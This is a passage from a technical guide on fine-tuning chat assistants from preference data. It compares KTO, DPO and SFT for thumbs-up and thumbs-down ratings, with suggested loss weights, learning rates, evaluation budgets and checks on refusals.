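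- For behaviour outside the training task, ask open-ended questions that give the model a chance to offer harmful advice, and include prompts that resemble the training prompts. Wrong hints can show whether it has learned to copy the user.

The same training can raise some scores and lower others. After the Olmo 3 team extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, but its chat score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. A developer should decide how large a drop is acceptable before seeing the results, because afterward it is tempting to excuse the faults of whichever model has the highest main score.

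### A worked choice: thumbs-up and thumbs-down data

Suppose a small team runs a chat assistant with 8 billion parameters. Users have given 18,000 responses a thumbs-up and 2,000 a thumbs-down, and almost no prompt has more than one rated response. The team has the budget for about 24 short training runs but not for a large reinforcement learning project.

DPO is not an option yet because the team has no preference pairs. The main candidates are KTO and the binary classifier loss from Jung and colleagues, both of which learn from single judgements. SFT on the thumbs-up responses is a useful third candidate because it would show whether the thumbs-down ratings add anything.

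Before training, the team should check whether the ratings reflect the quality of the responses. A user who asks for something dangerous may give a correct refusal a thumbs-down, and KTO would then make such refusals less likely. The team should relabel or remove these examples. Difficult prompts may also get more negative ratings even when the answers are as good as possible, and a pointwise loss can't correct for this.

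Positive and negative ratings need different weights in KTO because there are nine times as many positive ones. If the weight on each positive rating, $\lambda_D$, is 1, the team should set the weight on each negative rating, $\lambda_U$, between 6 and 9. This keeps the ratio of the total weights within the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. If avoiding harmful answers matters more than producing good ones, the team should set $\lambda_U$ above 9.

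The KTO paper recommends starting with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. It suggests a $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.5 if the starting model is already strong, as a finished chat assistant probably is, and between 0.01 and 0.1 if the model has already had SFT on the same data. If the implicit rewards of good and bad responses both fall during training, the learning rate is probably too high.

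The team could give each of the three losses six runs, then retrain each at its best setting with two more seeds, for a total of 24 runs. People who don't know which model wrote each answer could then compare the finalists' answers to 400 new prompts. With one comparison per prompt, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 5 points, so a win rate of 53% would not be enough to choose a loss. The team could still reject a loss on the basis of a clear drop in refusals alone.

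If KTO clearly beats SFT and passes the other tests, the team should use it. If the two perform about equally well, SFT is the better choice because it is simpler and needs no reference model. The team could also start showing some users two answers side by side, which would make DPO possible in the next round. With a larger budget, it could train a reward model on the ratings and use it to rank new responses from the assistant.
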